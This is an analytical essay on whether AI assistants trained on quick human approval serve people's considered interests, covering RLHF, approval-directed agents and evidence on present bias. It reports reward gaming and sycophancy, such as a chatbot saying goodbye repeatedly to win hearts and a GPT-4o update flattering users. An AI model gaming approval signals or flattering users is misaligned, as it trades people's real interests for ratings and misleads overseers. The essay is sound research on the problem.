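# Whether predicting a person's near-term approval serves their considered interests

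## Agents that act on predicted approval, and what "near-term" means

Developers train most AI assistants partly on human judgement. People compare or rate a model's outputs, a second model learns to predict those ratings, and further training pushes the assistant towards outputs with high predicted ratings. People usually give their ratings soon after reading an answer, before finding out whether the advice was any good.

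A person's near-term approval is the rating they give, or would give, at that early point. It can differ from their considered interests, meaning what is good for them by the standard they would endorse when informed and reflecting. People often approve in the moment of things they had planned to avoid and later regret. Economists attribute some of this to present bias, the extra weight people give to whatever happens now. So an AI system that acts to gain near-term approval might learn to give its principal, the person it acts for, what they want in the moment at the expense of their considered interests.

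How serious this is depends a good deal on what kind of approval the system predicts, which can range from a heart emoji on a chat message to a judgment someone reaches after an afternoon of thought.

### From ratings to a training target

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward, which somebody has to supply. In a video game, the reward can be the score. Nobody has a formula for scoring a simulated robot's backflip, although anyone can recognise a good one on sight. Having a person score every attempt would take too much time, because the agent needs hundreds or thousands of hours of practice.

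The way round this, which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled up to deep neural networks, was to train a stand-in for the person. Contractors watched pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and picked the one they preferred, or called it a tie. A neural network, the reward model, learned to attach a number to each moment of behaviour so that the totals predicted the contractors' choices:

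P(A preferred to B) = e^R(A) / (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

Here R(A) is the sum of the predicted rewards over clip A. If the two clips have equal totals, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred. A clip that leads by one point has a 73% chance, and one that leads by two has an 88% chance. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting the odds that one beats the other. Training adjusts the network's predicted rewards until the probabilities fit the recorded choices as closely as possible, while the agent learns to maximise the predicted reward and produces new clips for people to compare. About an hour of human time was enough to teach the backflip.

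The formula in that paper has no discounting, so it treats the rater as indifferent to when things happen within a clip. Christiano and colleagues note in a footnote that inferring the human's own discount function would also have been reasonable. They assume a 10% chance that the person answers at random, which accounts only for random errors. If raters are consistently biased, the reward model learns the bias as a preference.

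Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the same method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3. A team of 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers, which the model learned to imitate. They then ranked alternative answers to the same prompt, a reward model learned to predict the rankings, and reinforcement learning tuned the language model to score well on the prediction. This procedure is now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The contractors preferred the output of a tuned model with 1.3 billion parameters to that of the original with 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure fits the model to the "stated preferences" of a specific group, mostly their labellers and researchers.

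Those labellers were judging answers to other people's questions. Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta argued in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) that contractors who follow guidelines may not share the priorities of everyday users, and the team also trained on users' own reactions. Users of Meta's chatbot can press and hold a message to add a heart, and about one message in a thousand gets one. The team trained a classifier on a million logged responses, with the share of hearted responses raised to a tenth of the sample, to estimate the probability that a response earns a heart. They used that probability as one of three rewards, alongside helpfulness and safety scores derived from annotators' judgements.

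Training commonly combines user approval with other signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes giving the model a prompt, rating its responses according to a set of reward signals, and making higher-rated responses more likely. These signals include whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe, and whether users like it.

### The approval-directed agent

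Paul Christiano, the first-listed author of the 2017 paper, has also proposed a much more deliberate use of approval. His essay *Approval directed agents*, on the Arbital site and later included in his 2018 sequence *Iterated Amplification*, imagines a human overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Whenever Arthur acts, he estimates the rating Hugh would give each available action "if he considered it at length" and takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent instead searches for actions that lead to a particular outcome.

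Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate an action from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Hugh does not have to rate anything himself. The imagined Hugh can also have things the real one lacks, such as powerful computers, a staff of assistants or hindsight.

The rating scale affects how much risk an agent that acts on predicted approval will take. In the Arbital essay, Arthur is deciding whether to drive over a bridge that he thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and he believes Hugh knows for certain whether it will hold. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, Arthur drives, because driving is 99% likely to be the best action. Hugh should rate risky behaviour lower, or give ratings that reflect how bad the bad outcome is. A thumbs-up has the same defect as the 1-or-0 ratings, because it records that an answer was well received but not how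 much was at stake.

Christiano's main reason for expecting such an agent to be safe is that it should "fail gracefully". If Hugh is feeling apathetic and evaluates proposals only superficially, Arthur behaves lackadaisically, and somebody notices and fixes it. An agent with a slightly wrong goal is worse, because it has a reason to hide the problem from people who would correct it. The drawback is that Arthur does only what looks good to both of them. In chess, for example, he makes the moves Hugh thinks are good, which may not be good.

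A companion essay, *Act-based agents*, also on Arbital, places approval-directed agents in a wider family. Act-based agents also include imitators, which do what the user would tell them to do, and "narrow value learners", which take the actions the user would prefer them to take. All of them follow the user's "short-term instrumental preferences", meaning preferences about the next step, rather than a theory of what the user ultimately values. Christiano thinks this makes them robust, because even a very crude model of human beings is enough to predict that they would not approve of being killed. An agent whose interpretation is only roughly right will still do things like consult the user and avoid manipulation, which allows correction later.

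Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, objected that a system modelling humans might generalise badly. For instance, it might conclude that people approve of whatever maximises some utility function, get that function slightly wrong, and then do something irreversible. Christiano replied that such a prediction would look comically bad to any human, so the dispute is about how hard it is for a machine to notice the same thing.

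He concedes that act-based agents have only as much foresight as their user, and behave wisely only if the user is wise. The argument for graceful failure looks weakest here against the worry that approval reflects what the user wants in the moment, because it relies on somebody noticing the failure. An apathetic Hugh gets visibly sloppy work, but a Hugh who favours what is pleasant tonight gets pleasant evenings, and he would inspect the result with the same judgement that produced it. He might notice the problem months later, when the consequences appear, but Arthur will have been acting on that preference all that time.

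The post *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics* treats the idea and iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), the training scheme Christiano built around it, as separate foundations of his programme. The idea relies on a rating made at length, but the ratings people actually supply are much quicker. The contractors in the 2017 experiments saw clips lasting one or two seconds and answered in three to five seconds on average. Hugh's few hours are a couple of thousand times longer. Han and colleagues also observed that people often add a heart to close a conversation on a warm note, so the hearts in Meta's data were not always verdicts on the answer.

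### Four things "near-term" can mean

Hugh's rating and the user's heart could both go by the name of short-term approval, and the ambiguity has caused trouble before. In the comments on Christiano's post *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), the researcher Wei Dai complained that a vague notion of "short-term preferences" was doing two jobs. It seemed to mean very narrow preferences when Christiano argued that his agents were safe, and much broader ones when he argued that they could compete with other AI systems. Another commenter, riceissa, tried to sort it out by listing six ways in which a preference can be short or long:

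- how far into the future it reaches, and how heavily it discounts what comes later;
- whether the agent goes by an estimate of how good its next act is, or optimises the future more freely towards a goal;
- how much reflection the person has done;
- how far the search for a plan goes, and so whether it turns up consequences that a shallower search would miss;
- whether the preference is *de dicto* or *de re* (roughly, whether the agent aims at "whatever this person wants" under that description, or at the particular things the person in fact wants);
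- whether the person can understand the reasoning behind an action unaided, or can only evaluate it by some procedure that uses AI assistants.

The list is untidy, and riceissa suspected that the *de dicto* item might duplicate one of the others. Christiano replied that by "short" he meant short in time horizon and going act by act, and that by "on reflection" he meant that the person has reflected a great deal. He treated the remaining items as separate matters. He saw how far the search goes, for example, as a question of how good the AI is at optimising, whatever it optimises. He thought it most important to distinguish carefully between preferences as elicited, which are what people say when asked, and preferences on reflection.

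A slightly different list of four items is more useful for the worry about approval. It keeps horizon and reflection from riceissa's list, turns the act-by-act item into a question about planning, and adds a new item, when the rating arrives.

A person may rate an act beforehand, during the conversation, or a year later, once the results are known. "Near-term approval" refers only to the timing of the rating. The person gives it during or just after the interaction, before the main consequences.

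How soon a person rates an action is separate from how far ahead they look when rating it. Someone can reject a third drink on the spot because of how they would feel the next morning.

How long the rater reflects is also independent of how far ahead the rater looks. A person can judge the distant future quickly or spend hours considering how the next ten minutes will feel.

The last of the four applies to the machine. Reinforcement learning normally credits an action with the later rewards it leads to as well as its own, so the agent learns to act in ways that set up later rewards. Under myopic optimisation, each action is credited only with its immediate score, so the agent has no such incentive. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, in a post about their work at Google DeepMind, distinguish two ways a trained system can come to account for the future. In "foresight-via-reward", the person assigning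 rewards thinks ahead and gives higher ones to actions that look useful for later. In "foresight-via-optimization", the training algorithm itself optimises for later rewards.

The accompanying paper, *MONA* (2025), describes an agent whose only foresight comes from a human overseer. The reward for each step is r = r^I + r^A, where r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is "non-myopic approval", the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent maximises this sum for the current step and ignores rewards from later steps. Approval must not depend on what happens after the action, but Farquhar and colleagues allow it to draw on almost anything else, including up to thousands of hours of human research on a single action. The agent can therefore plan one step at a time while acting on an overseer's view of the next ten years.

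By contrast, the 2017 agents maximised the sum of predicted rewards over whole runs, using predictions based on judgements of a second or two of footage.

| | When the rating comes | How far ahead the rater looks | How long the rater reflects | How far ahead the agent plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clips in Christiano and colleagues | Just after the behaviour | The clip shows one or two seconds | Three to five seconds | The whole run |
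| Hearts in Han and colleagues | During the chat | Up to the user | Up to the user | One response |
| Approval-directed agent | Before the act, as a prediction | As far as the overseer chooses | A few hours, hypothetically | One act |
| *MONA* | Before the consequences | As far as the overseer can forecast | From moments to thousands of hours | One step |

### The candy objection

Abram Demski, a researcher who writes on the same forum, stated the worry most sharply in the same comment thread. Christiano had said that corrigibility, an AI system's readiness to accept correction and leave people in control, is about short-term preferences on reflection. Demski asked why "short" should refer to the time horizon at all. He pointed out that people do, on reflection, like the taste of candy and junk food, and refrain only because of longer-term concerns. An AI that serves their short-term preferences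 and sets those concerns aside should therefore conclude that they want candy. Extending "short" from ten minutes to a hundred years would solve the candy problem, but the system would then disregard anything people think about the time after that.

Christiano answered that he and Demski had read the phrase differently. He meant preferences about what happens in the near future, and how he ranks a near-future event "will likely be based on its consequences", including much later ones. A person who ranks this evening's options that way puts the candy low because of what it leads to. Demski had described a terminal preference over the near future, which is a liking for near events for their own sake, regardless of what comes later. Christiano said he seldom thought about preferences of that kind. His usual examples of short-term preferences were staying in control, being well informed and acquiring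 resources, which people want mainly for their later benefits.

Christiano's reply works as an account of what he meant. An agent that serves near-term preferences need not serve candy, provided the person ranks near-term options by where they lead. But whether people do this when they rate a response is an empirical question, which Christiano can't settle by stipulating that he means their considered preferences. A user who has just received a cheerful response at one in the morning may not think about the next day before pressing the heart. Present bias is one reason to doubt that people give later consequences full weight in their ratings.

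riceissa raised a further difficulty that cuts the other way. A person on reflection would presumably disagree with their current self about many things, since that is the point of reflecting, and so an AI that follows the reflective verdict is likely to leave the current user unhappy. Christiano's answer was that he would still rather have an AI that satisfied his actual preferences than any other kind. Perhaps so. But that AI would sometimes collect poor ratings, and a developer who trains on those ratings would train the behaviour away.

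### The argument in three premises

With the terms apart, the worry becomes an argument:

1. Training rewards predicted near-term approval.
2. Near-term approval departs systematically from considered interests.
3. Optimisation finds the departure and widens it.

If all three hold, a system trained this way will seek the principal's near-term approval at the expense of their considered interests, and more effective training will make the problem worse.

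The first premise is true of part of what shapes these agents, and the size of that part varies. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 generations of chat models for Meta's social apps, in which the main reward came from trained annotators ranking replies by how engaging they were. The team also built models to predict whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. They found such user signals noisy even after heavy filtering, so they used these two models only to select training examples, and they called the effective use of user signals in reinforcement learning an open question. Annotators' rankings are still near-term, since they come before any consequences, but they express the annotator's approval rather than the user's. An annotator ranking replies to a stranger's late-night message may not feel the stranger's temptation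 to stay up, and doesn't know what the stranger had planned to do with the evening.

The important word in the second premise is "systematically". If people's quick ratings differed from their considered interests only at random, the errors would average out over a large dataset, and a reward model that allowed for random error would still work. The argument requires errors that lean in one direction. Present bias would produce these, as would a taste for flattery. False belief would too, since people approve of wrong answers when they cannot tell that they are wrong. These causes call for different remedies. Giving raters better information helps with false belief but may do nothing for someone who already knows they will regret what they approve.

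An experiment with Meta's heart data directly demonstrates the third premise. In that data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart. Han and colleagues trained three otherwise identical models with weights of 0, 0.1 (moderate) and 0.3 (aggressive) on the predicted heart, and tested each on at least a million live prompts. Hearts rose by 9.7% with the moderate weight and by 28% with the aggressive one. The share of responses containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.0% and then 2.8%, and the aggressive model sometimes said goodbye turn after turn to users who had given no sign of leaving. The helpfulness score fell by 4% for the moderate model and 16% for the aggressive one, although the paper's introduction describes helpfulness as maintained. Training therefore did find a gap between the rating and what it stood for, and a heavier weight widened it. This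 gap came from a quirk in when people press hearts, which is quite different from a bias in how they judge their own good.

A closer case came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days for sycophancy, or telling users what pleases them. OpenAI reported that the model had also been validating doubts and "urging impulsive actions". The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, and the company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. Early tests had looked fine because the users who tried the new model liked it. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Because the update combined several changes, nobody can say how much of the shift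 the ratings caused.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect the third premise to hold. Commenting on *Act-based agents*, Ryan Carey granted that actions close to what humans ordinarily do may well be good enough, and that an agent sampling from such actions would inherit their safety. But an agent that optimises searches for extremes, where the model of human approval is most likely to be wrong. Christiano had himself written that Hugh might rate some actions highly because he misunderstands them, and that an agent maximising Hugh's approval might find and take those actions. He hoped for an agent whose internal reasoning steps Hugh would also endorse, and which would therefore never search for Hugh's mistakes. Reinforcement learning against a reward model offers no such protection, because it strengthens any behaviour that raises the predicted rating, including behaviour that Hugh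 would rate highly by mistake.

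## Present bias and preference reversals

Present bias could make near-term ratings err in a consistent direction, as the second premise requires. Economists have measured it for decades, though mostly in choices rather than ratings. They ask people to choose something in advance, ask again when the moment arrives, and count how many change their minds. In one classic experiment, more than a third did, and nearly all of them switched to the option that was more immediately pleasant. It is hard to determine how much of this switching is due to bias.

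### Why steady discounting never reverses a choice

Most people would rather have a good thing soon than late. The standard economic model of this, exponential discounting, multiplies the value of an outcome by the same factor, δ, for every period of delay:

U = u₀ + δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …

Here u₀ is how good the present period is, u₁ is how good the next one is, and so on, and δ is at most 1. If δ is 0.9 per day, a pleasure worth 10 today counts for 9 when a day away and 8.1 when two days away.

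Suppose someone must choose between a small reward x on Friday and a larger one, y, on Saturday. On Friday they compare x with δy. On Monday they compare δ⁴x with δ⁵y. The extra δ⁴ multiplies both sides, so the comparison comes out the same. The same is true for any pair of dates and any δ. A very impatient person chooses the Friday reward whether asked on Monday or on Friday, and a patient person chooses the Saturday reward on both days. Neither has a reason to change their mind as Friday gets closer.

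A reversal requires a different pattern of discounting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) depicts the values of two rewards over time as curves that cross. When both rewards are far off, the larger, later one is valued more, but the value of the smaller, earlier one rises steeply as it gets close and for a while exceeds that of the larger one.

The usual way to model this is quasi-hyperbolic discounting. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak proposed the formula in 1968, and in the 1990s David Laibson, and Ted O'Donoghue with Matthew Rabin, put it to work on problems of self-control:

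U = u₀ + β(δu₁ + δ²u₂ + δ³u₃ + …)

The new factor β, when it is below 1, reduces the value of everything after the present by the same proportion. If β equals 1, the formula is exponential discounting again. When both outcomes lie in the future, β applies to both and doesn't affect which one the person prefers. Once one of them arrives, β reduces only the value of the other, so it can affect the preference.

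Suppose β = 0.7 and there is no other discounting (δ = 1). Staying up for a late-night chat is worth +6 to a person that night and −8 the next day, because of tiredness and work left undone. A day ahead, both effects are in the future, so the chat is worth 0.7 × (6 − 8) = −1.4, and the person plans to go to bed. On the night itself, it is worth 6 − (0.7 × 8) = +0.4, and they approve of staying up. By the next morning, only the tiredness and undone work are left. They have learned nothing new in between, and the chat was exactly as good and as bad as they expected.

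Strong impatience alone doesn't cause a preference reversal. If the same person discounted steadily, with δ = 0.7 per day and β = 1, the chat would be worth +0.4 on the night and 0.7 × 0.4 = +0.28 the day before. Both values are positive, so they would plan to stay up and then do so. An assistant that kept them talking would be giving them what they had planned, even if other people disapproved of the plan.

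The model also implies a limit on how harmful an approved option can be. If an option brings a benefit b now and a harm c later, the person refuses it in advance when c is larger than b, but approves it in the moment when βc is smaller than b. The two judgments conflict only when c lies between b and b/β. If b is 6 and β is 0.7, that range runs from 6 to about 8.6, and the person refuses anything more harmful even in the moment. The harm present bias can do in a single decision therefore depends on how far β falls below 1.

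### Foreseeing one's own bias

People with the same β can differ in what they expect of themselves. O'Donoghue and Rabin call a person sophisticated if they correctly predict how present-biased they will be, and naive if they do not. Economists use β̂ for the β that a person believes they will have.

A fully naive person has a β̂ of 1. They expect to value the late-night chat at 6 − 8 = −2 when the time comes, and so expect to turn it down. A sophisticated person with a β̂ of 0.7 expects to value it at +0.4 and give in. If they dislike that prospect, they have a reason to make the chat unavailable beforehand.

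People who are partly aware of their present bias behave more like the naive person than might be expected. Someone whose β is 0.7 but who believes it is 0.8 recognizes most of the bias, yet still predicts a value of 6 − 6.4 = −0.4, plans to refuse, and then accepts.

Those numbers are close to the estimates from a 2026 online experiment by Claudia Cerrone and her co-authors. Over three days, participants chose how many strings of characters to transcribe at various rates of pay, for the same day and for later days, and predicted some of their later choices. They chose 14% fewer tasks when the work was immediate, and predicted they would choose 10% fewer. Estimates of β for effort ran from 0.70 to 0.79, and estimates of β̂ from 0.80 to 0.88. The gap between actual and predicted behaviour was not statistically significant in the simplest comparison, so the experiment alone is weak evidence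 of partial naivety. But *Dynamic Preference "Reversals" and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021) reports that studies that measure both actual and predicted behaviour typically find people partly aware of their inconsistency.

### Snacks, films and tedious work

In *Predicting Hunger*, the classic demonstration of a reversal, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered a free snack, to be delivered in a week, to each of 200 employees at workplaces in Amsterdam, including banks, a hospital and several shops. The employees could choose healthy snacks (apples and bananas) or unhealthy ones (Mars bars, Snickers bars, crisps and borrelnoten, a crunchy coated peanut). The experimenters returned at the promised time and asked everyone what they wanted right away, without mentioning the earlier choice. If people felt bound by their first choice, the experimenters told them they could have anything.

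About half of the people chose fruit when they picked a snack a week ahead, but only 17% chose it on the day. Almost everyone who switched went from a healthy snack to an unhealthy one. About 70 of the 99 people who had ordered a healthy snack did this, while only about five of the other 101 switched to fruit.

The experiment also measured an effect of current hunger that is easy to mistake for present bias. Some people chose their snack in advance just after lunch, and others chose late in the afternoon, when most would be hungry. Among people due to receive the snack after lunch, 26% of those asked after lunch chose an unhealthy one, compared with 44% of those asked in the late afternoon. Hunger at the time of asking affected what people chose for a time when they would not be hungry. Psychologists call this an empathy gap, a failure to imagine wanting something different from what one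 wants now. It is a mistake in prediction, and a person with no present bias (a β of 1) could still make it.

But hunger can't account for the main result. A quarter of the participants made both choices after lunch, in the same state each time, and the unhealthy share of their choices still rose from 26% to about 70%. They could have predicted what they would want by noticing what they already wanted. Read and van Leeuwen compare them to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. These smokers know how strong the craving is because they feel it as they make the promise, yet they demand restraint of their future selves that they won't show now.

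People also choose between the worthy and the immediately appealing when they rent films. Daniel Read, George Loewenstein and Shobana Kalyanaraman studied choices between high-brow and low-brow video rentals in 1999. Katherine Milkman, Todd Rogers and Max Bazerman extended the work to DVD rentals in 2009 with a quasi-experiment, which uses naturally occurring differences instead of random assignment. Strack and Taubinsky group both with the snack study because all three look for a systematic difference between what people choose ahead of time and what they choose when the time comes. The film studies extend the evidence to entertainment, which is closer to chatbot use than snacks are, but any problem with the inference from the snack study applies to them too.

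Much of the other early evidence came from asking people to choose between sums of money on different dates. Money is awkward to use because the model is about when people enjoy or endure things, and someone who receives $20 today may spend it next month. *Working over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2015) studied choices about both tedious tasks and cash. Participants divided a quantity of work between two dates, first in advance and then again when the earlier date had come. They showed considerably more present bias in these choices than in choices about money, where there was very little inconsistency.

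Some studies do find present bias for money. In *Present bias for monetary and dietary rewards*, Cheung, Tymula and Wang (2020) studied 697 low-income high-school students in China, who made choices about both money and food. The students took 4.2% more food and 7% more money on the earlier date when they decided that day than when they decided in advance. Present bias for money was moderately correlated with present bias for food, and it better predicted smoking, drinking, body mass index and school results. Cheung and colleagues suggest that other careful studies may have missed present bias for money because their better-off participants had few self-control problems. Poorer students may also need the cash sooner, which would produce the same choices without any bias.

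### How far below 1 is β?

Imai, Rutter and Camerer (2019), in *Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets*, collected 220 estimates of the present-bias parameter β from 28 articles. All the estimates came from experiments in which people divide a budget between an earlier and a later date at a range of interest rates. About 77% of the estimates were below 1. The pooled estimate was about 0.95 overall, close to 1 for money, and roughly 0.9 for effort.

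*A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) is later and broader, covering 86 studies. The published version gives a β of 0.938 for money, after correcting for selective reporting, and 0.750 for everything else. Present bias was stronger for effort than for money, and strongest for rewards such as real consumption.

The last column below applies each estimate to the late-night chat. It gives the largest loss tomorrow that a person would still approve for a benefit of 6 tonight, again with no other discounting. Without present bias, the figure would be 6.

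| | Reward | Pooled β | Largest later cost approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imai and colleagues | Money | 0.976 to 0.994, depending on the model | 6.0 to 6.1 |
| Imai and colleagues | Effort | 0.880 to 0.907, depending on the model | 6.6 to 6.8 |
| *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* | Money | 0.938 (95% interval 0.905 to 0.972) | 6.4 |
| *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* | Non-monetary | 0.750 (95% interval 0.643 to 0.857) | 8.0 |

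With the chat's cost of 8 in the example, a person with a β of 0.75 is exactly indifferent. A β of 0.7 is within the interval for non-monetary rewards, but it implies stronger present bias than the central estimate and far stronger bias than the pooled money studies support.

The non-monetary figure is probably the better guide for ratings of a conversation, because people can't save the pleasure of a conversation for later as they can save money. This is a guess by analogy, since these experiments measured choices about work, food and cash, and rating something is different from choosing it.

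The effort estimates are also somewhat uncertain. Researchers who expect present bias may be slower to write up results that show none, and Imai and colleagues found signs of modest selective reporting favoring present bias, apparently stronger for effort than for money. One common correction moved the effort estimate to 0.993, which is statistically indistinguishable from no bias, while two others gave 0.904 and 0.927. With only 24 effort estimates from nine studies, the result depends a good deal on which correction is used. The later meta-analysis found no evidence of selective reporting among its non-monetary estimates.

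In the formula, "now" means the current period, whatever its length. Imai and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Ned Augenblick in which a delay of a few hours substantially reduced present bias. If the same holds for ratings, a rating collected the next morning may differ a lot from one collected while the conversation is still on the screen.

### When a reversal isn't bias

Someone who orders an apple and then takes a Mars bar has reversed their choice, but they don't necessarily have a β below 1. They may have learned something in the meantime, their circumstances or tastes may have changed, or they may have been unsure all along what they would want.

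Halevy (2015), in *Time Consistency*, separated some of these possibilities with an experiment on first-year economics students at the University of British Columbia. The students already had to attend a weekly tutorial, so waiting for a later payment required no extra trip. Each student answered three questions, and for each one Halevy recorded the smallest later sum the student would wait for.

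| | When asked | The choice |
|---|---|---|
| A | Today | $100 today, or $99 to $110 in one week |
| B | Today | $100 in four weeks, or $99 to $110 in five |
| C | Four weeks later | $100 that day, or $99 to $110 in one week |

Questions B and C are about the same two dates, asked four weeks apart. Each pair of answers tests a different property:

- If A equals B, the student's preferences are *stationary*. What matters is the gap between the two payments, and pushing both into the future changes nothing.
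- If A equals C, they are *time invariant*. The student treats "now or next week" the same way whatever the date.
- If B equals C, they are *time consistent*. The student sticks to the plan.

Any two of these equalities imply the third. Many researchers ask only A and B, on a single day, and call a person present-biased if that person demands more for waiting in A than in B. They can infer a later reversal from this only if time invariance also holds, which they assume.

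It often failed to hold. Of the 117 students in the main experiment, 25 gave equal answers to A and B but then changed their minds in C. A one-day test would have classified all of them as consistent. Another 15 gave different answers to A and B but kept to their plan, and the one-day test would have labelled eight of them present-biased. If β is fixed below 1, A and C should be equal and both higher than B. Three students fitted that pattern, as did five of the 59 in a second experiment.

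In the main group, 48% were time consistent, or 60% if a difference of one dollar counts as a tie. Of the 61 students who changed their answer, 37 became more impatient when the date arrived and 24 became more patient, a split that could easily be chance. The students wanted an average of $104.21 to wait a week when asked in advance, and $104.92 when the date arrived. This 71-cent difference could also be chance.

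Halevy suggests two reasons why patience might vary. One is a shortage of cash. Twenty-five students took the immediate $100 over every later sum in A or in C, and 18 of them were among the 37 who became more impatient. The other is trust. A payment today is certain but a promised one may not come, so a student who doubts the experimenter at first may insist on money now but be willing to wait once the promised date has arrived. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz cautions more generally against reading too much into failures of stationarity. He describes someone whose preferences about having wine on a particular day are not stationary, although the person never disagrees with their future self about whether to have it.

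These results are about money, where the meta-analyses also find little bias, so they don't refute the evidence from the snack choices. But Halevy criticises the effort study by Augenblick and colleagues on similar grounds. Participants made their advance decisions in a laboratory and their later ones online, so their surroundings changed as well as the date. Casari and Dragone (2015), in *Choice reversal without temptation*, also tracked people's plans over several dates and found widespread reversals and a demand for flexibility that impatience and present bias could not fully explain.

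Strack and Taubinsky pose a more serious challenge to the snack result by showing that a population with no present bias could have produced it. For example, a person might like the unhealthy snack better by 1 unit on 80% of afternoons, but feel gorged on the other 20% and like the healthy one better by 5. A week ahead, they can't tell which kind of afternoon it will be, so they order the healthy snack, which is better on average (0.2 × 5 − 0.8 × 1 = +0.2). On 80% of afternoons they then switch to the unhealthy snack, and they are right to switch because they like it better on those afternoons.

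Suppose 35% of people are like this, and the other 65% have the same tastes but already know what kind of afternoon is coming. Then 48% will order a healthy snack in advance and 20% will take one on the day, with nobody switching from unhealthy to healthy. The real figures were 49% and 17%.

About 70% of those who ordered fruit in Amsterdam later abandoned it. If they all had the same chance of wanting fruit on the day, ordering it made sense only if their preference for fruit on the few days they wanted it was at least 2.4 times as strong as their preference against it on the other days. So large a difference seems implausible for a snack, but the data cannot exclude it because they show only which snack people took, not how strongly they preferred it.

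The difficulty is general. Strack and Taubinsky prove that if people have a favourite option and like others less the further they are from it, observed choices rule out consistent preferences only when people reverse their ranking of some pair of options every time, which real people rarely do. The same difficulty affects estimates of the size of a bias. In another of their examples, a person plans to divide their resources equally between two periods. When the first period comes, they use either 5/7 or 1/3 of the total, with equal probability. If they have just learned how much they value spending now, the data imply a β of about 0.67. If they have just learned how much they will value spending later, the same data imply a β of 1.2, a bias towards the future. A mixture of the two kinds of news gives a β of exactly 1.

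Mistaken beliefs can also produce reversals. A person who always underestimates how long a job will take will keep abandoning their plans, regardless of their degree of present bias (β).

### What survives

Researchers can get around this problem by measuring how much people care as well as what they choose. In the published version of their paper, Strack and Taubinsky (2026) show that researchers can identify inconsistency where people's preferences can be "priced out". Suppose a worker says, both in advance and on the day, how much money, payable later, they would need to do an extra hour of work. If the money is worth the same to them both times, whatever their mood, a rise in the price measures how much more they dislike the work once it is immediate. With enough such prices, researchers can tell a few strong dislikes from many weak ones.

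The experiment by Cerrone and her co-authors used wages in this way and still found present bias over effort, with the β of 0.70 to 0.79 given above. For money, β was between 0.95 and 1.09, which was not distinguishable from 1. The sample was small, at 80 people after the team excluded those whose answers were least coherent. But the strongest objection to the snack study applies much less here, and the estimate for effort is no closer to 1 than the pooled estimates.

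Ordinary experiments may understate present bias. To encourage honest answers across several decisions, researchers often carry out only one of them, picked at random, so a participant who chooses to work less today might not get to. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide thirty to fifty minutes of tasks between two weeks, deciding both two days ahead and when the work was imminent. Present bias was far greater when the decision was certain to take effect. A chatbot's reply is a certain and immediate reward, because the user has already read it when they rate it.

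Many people don't show present bias. In the effort and wages experiment, 47 of the 80 participants leaned towards present bias in their choices about effort, while for money 41 leaned one way and 39 the other. Earlier studies reviewed by Halevy mostly found that between 17% and 54% of people are less impatient when both dates are further away, which is the usual sign of present bias when all the choices are made on one day. A few found almost no sign of it. Strack and Taubinsky find that stable differences between people explain only a small part of who revises a choice on a given occasion. Much of the rest may be due to passing moods or news, so a single reversal is weak evidence that a particular person is biased.

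For effort and consumption, the evidence reasonably supports a β between about 0.75 and 0.9, with wide variation between people and more doubt about the lower end than the statistical intervals suggest. For money, β is nearer 1. In the simple model, people approve things whose later downside exceeds the immediate benefit by up to about a tenth if β is 0.9, or a third if it is 0.75. If users warmly approve of something whose downside is many times its benefit, present bias of this size cannot be the whole explanation, and a false belief or flattery becomes more likely. Small excesses can still add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a saver who spends each retirement contribution, as it falls due, on one more trivial indulgence before cutting back. Each indulgence costs little, but the saver may still end up with a very different life from the one they wanted.

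## What counts as a person's considered interests

Someone who plans an early night and then stays up chatting has made two conflicting judgements, and the conflict doesn't show which was right. One economist might trust the plan, because the person made it away from temptation. Another might trust the choice made at midnight, because people fully appreciate a pleasure only when it is in front of them. Bernheim and Rangel (2008) set out both positions in *Beyond Revealed Preference* and conclude that choices alone can't decide between them. To call someone's approval misplaced, one needs a standard of what is good for that person, and there are at least five serious candidates.

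### Trusting the plan

Economists who study present bias often take the long-run view, which treats a β below 1 as an error. They judge an option by its value with β set to 1. Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin used this approach in their 1999 work on procrastination. The late-night chat, worth +6 tonight and −8 tomorrow, comes to −2, so on this view approving of it is a mistake, however good it seems at the time.

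The best argument for this view is that the person wants a late chat only on the night itself. On any earlier day, they would have turned down tonight's chat. Even tonight, they want to go to bed on time tomorrow, because the pleasure and the downside of tomorrow's chat are both still in the future.

Bernheim and Rangel doubt that counting standpoints proves much. Earlier standpoints outnumber the moment of temptation if one counts dates, but counting the situations in which people usually decide might give the opposite result. An unusual standpoint can also be the best one for judging, and people may understand their needs most accurately when those needs are immediate. The long-run view works least well for people whose plans are the problem, such as someone who always plans too much work.

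### Counting only choices that don't conflict

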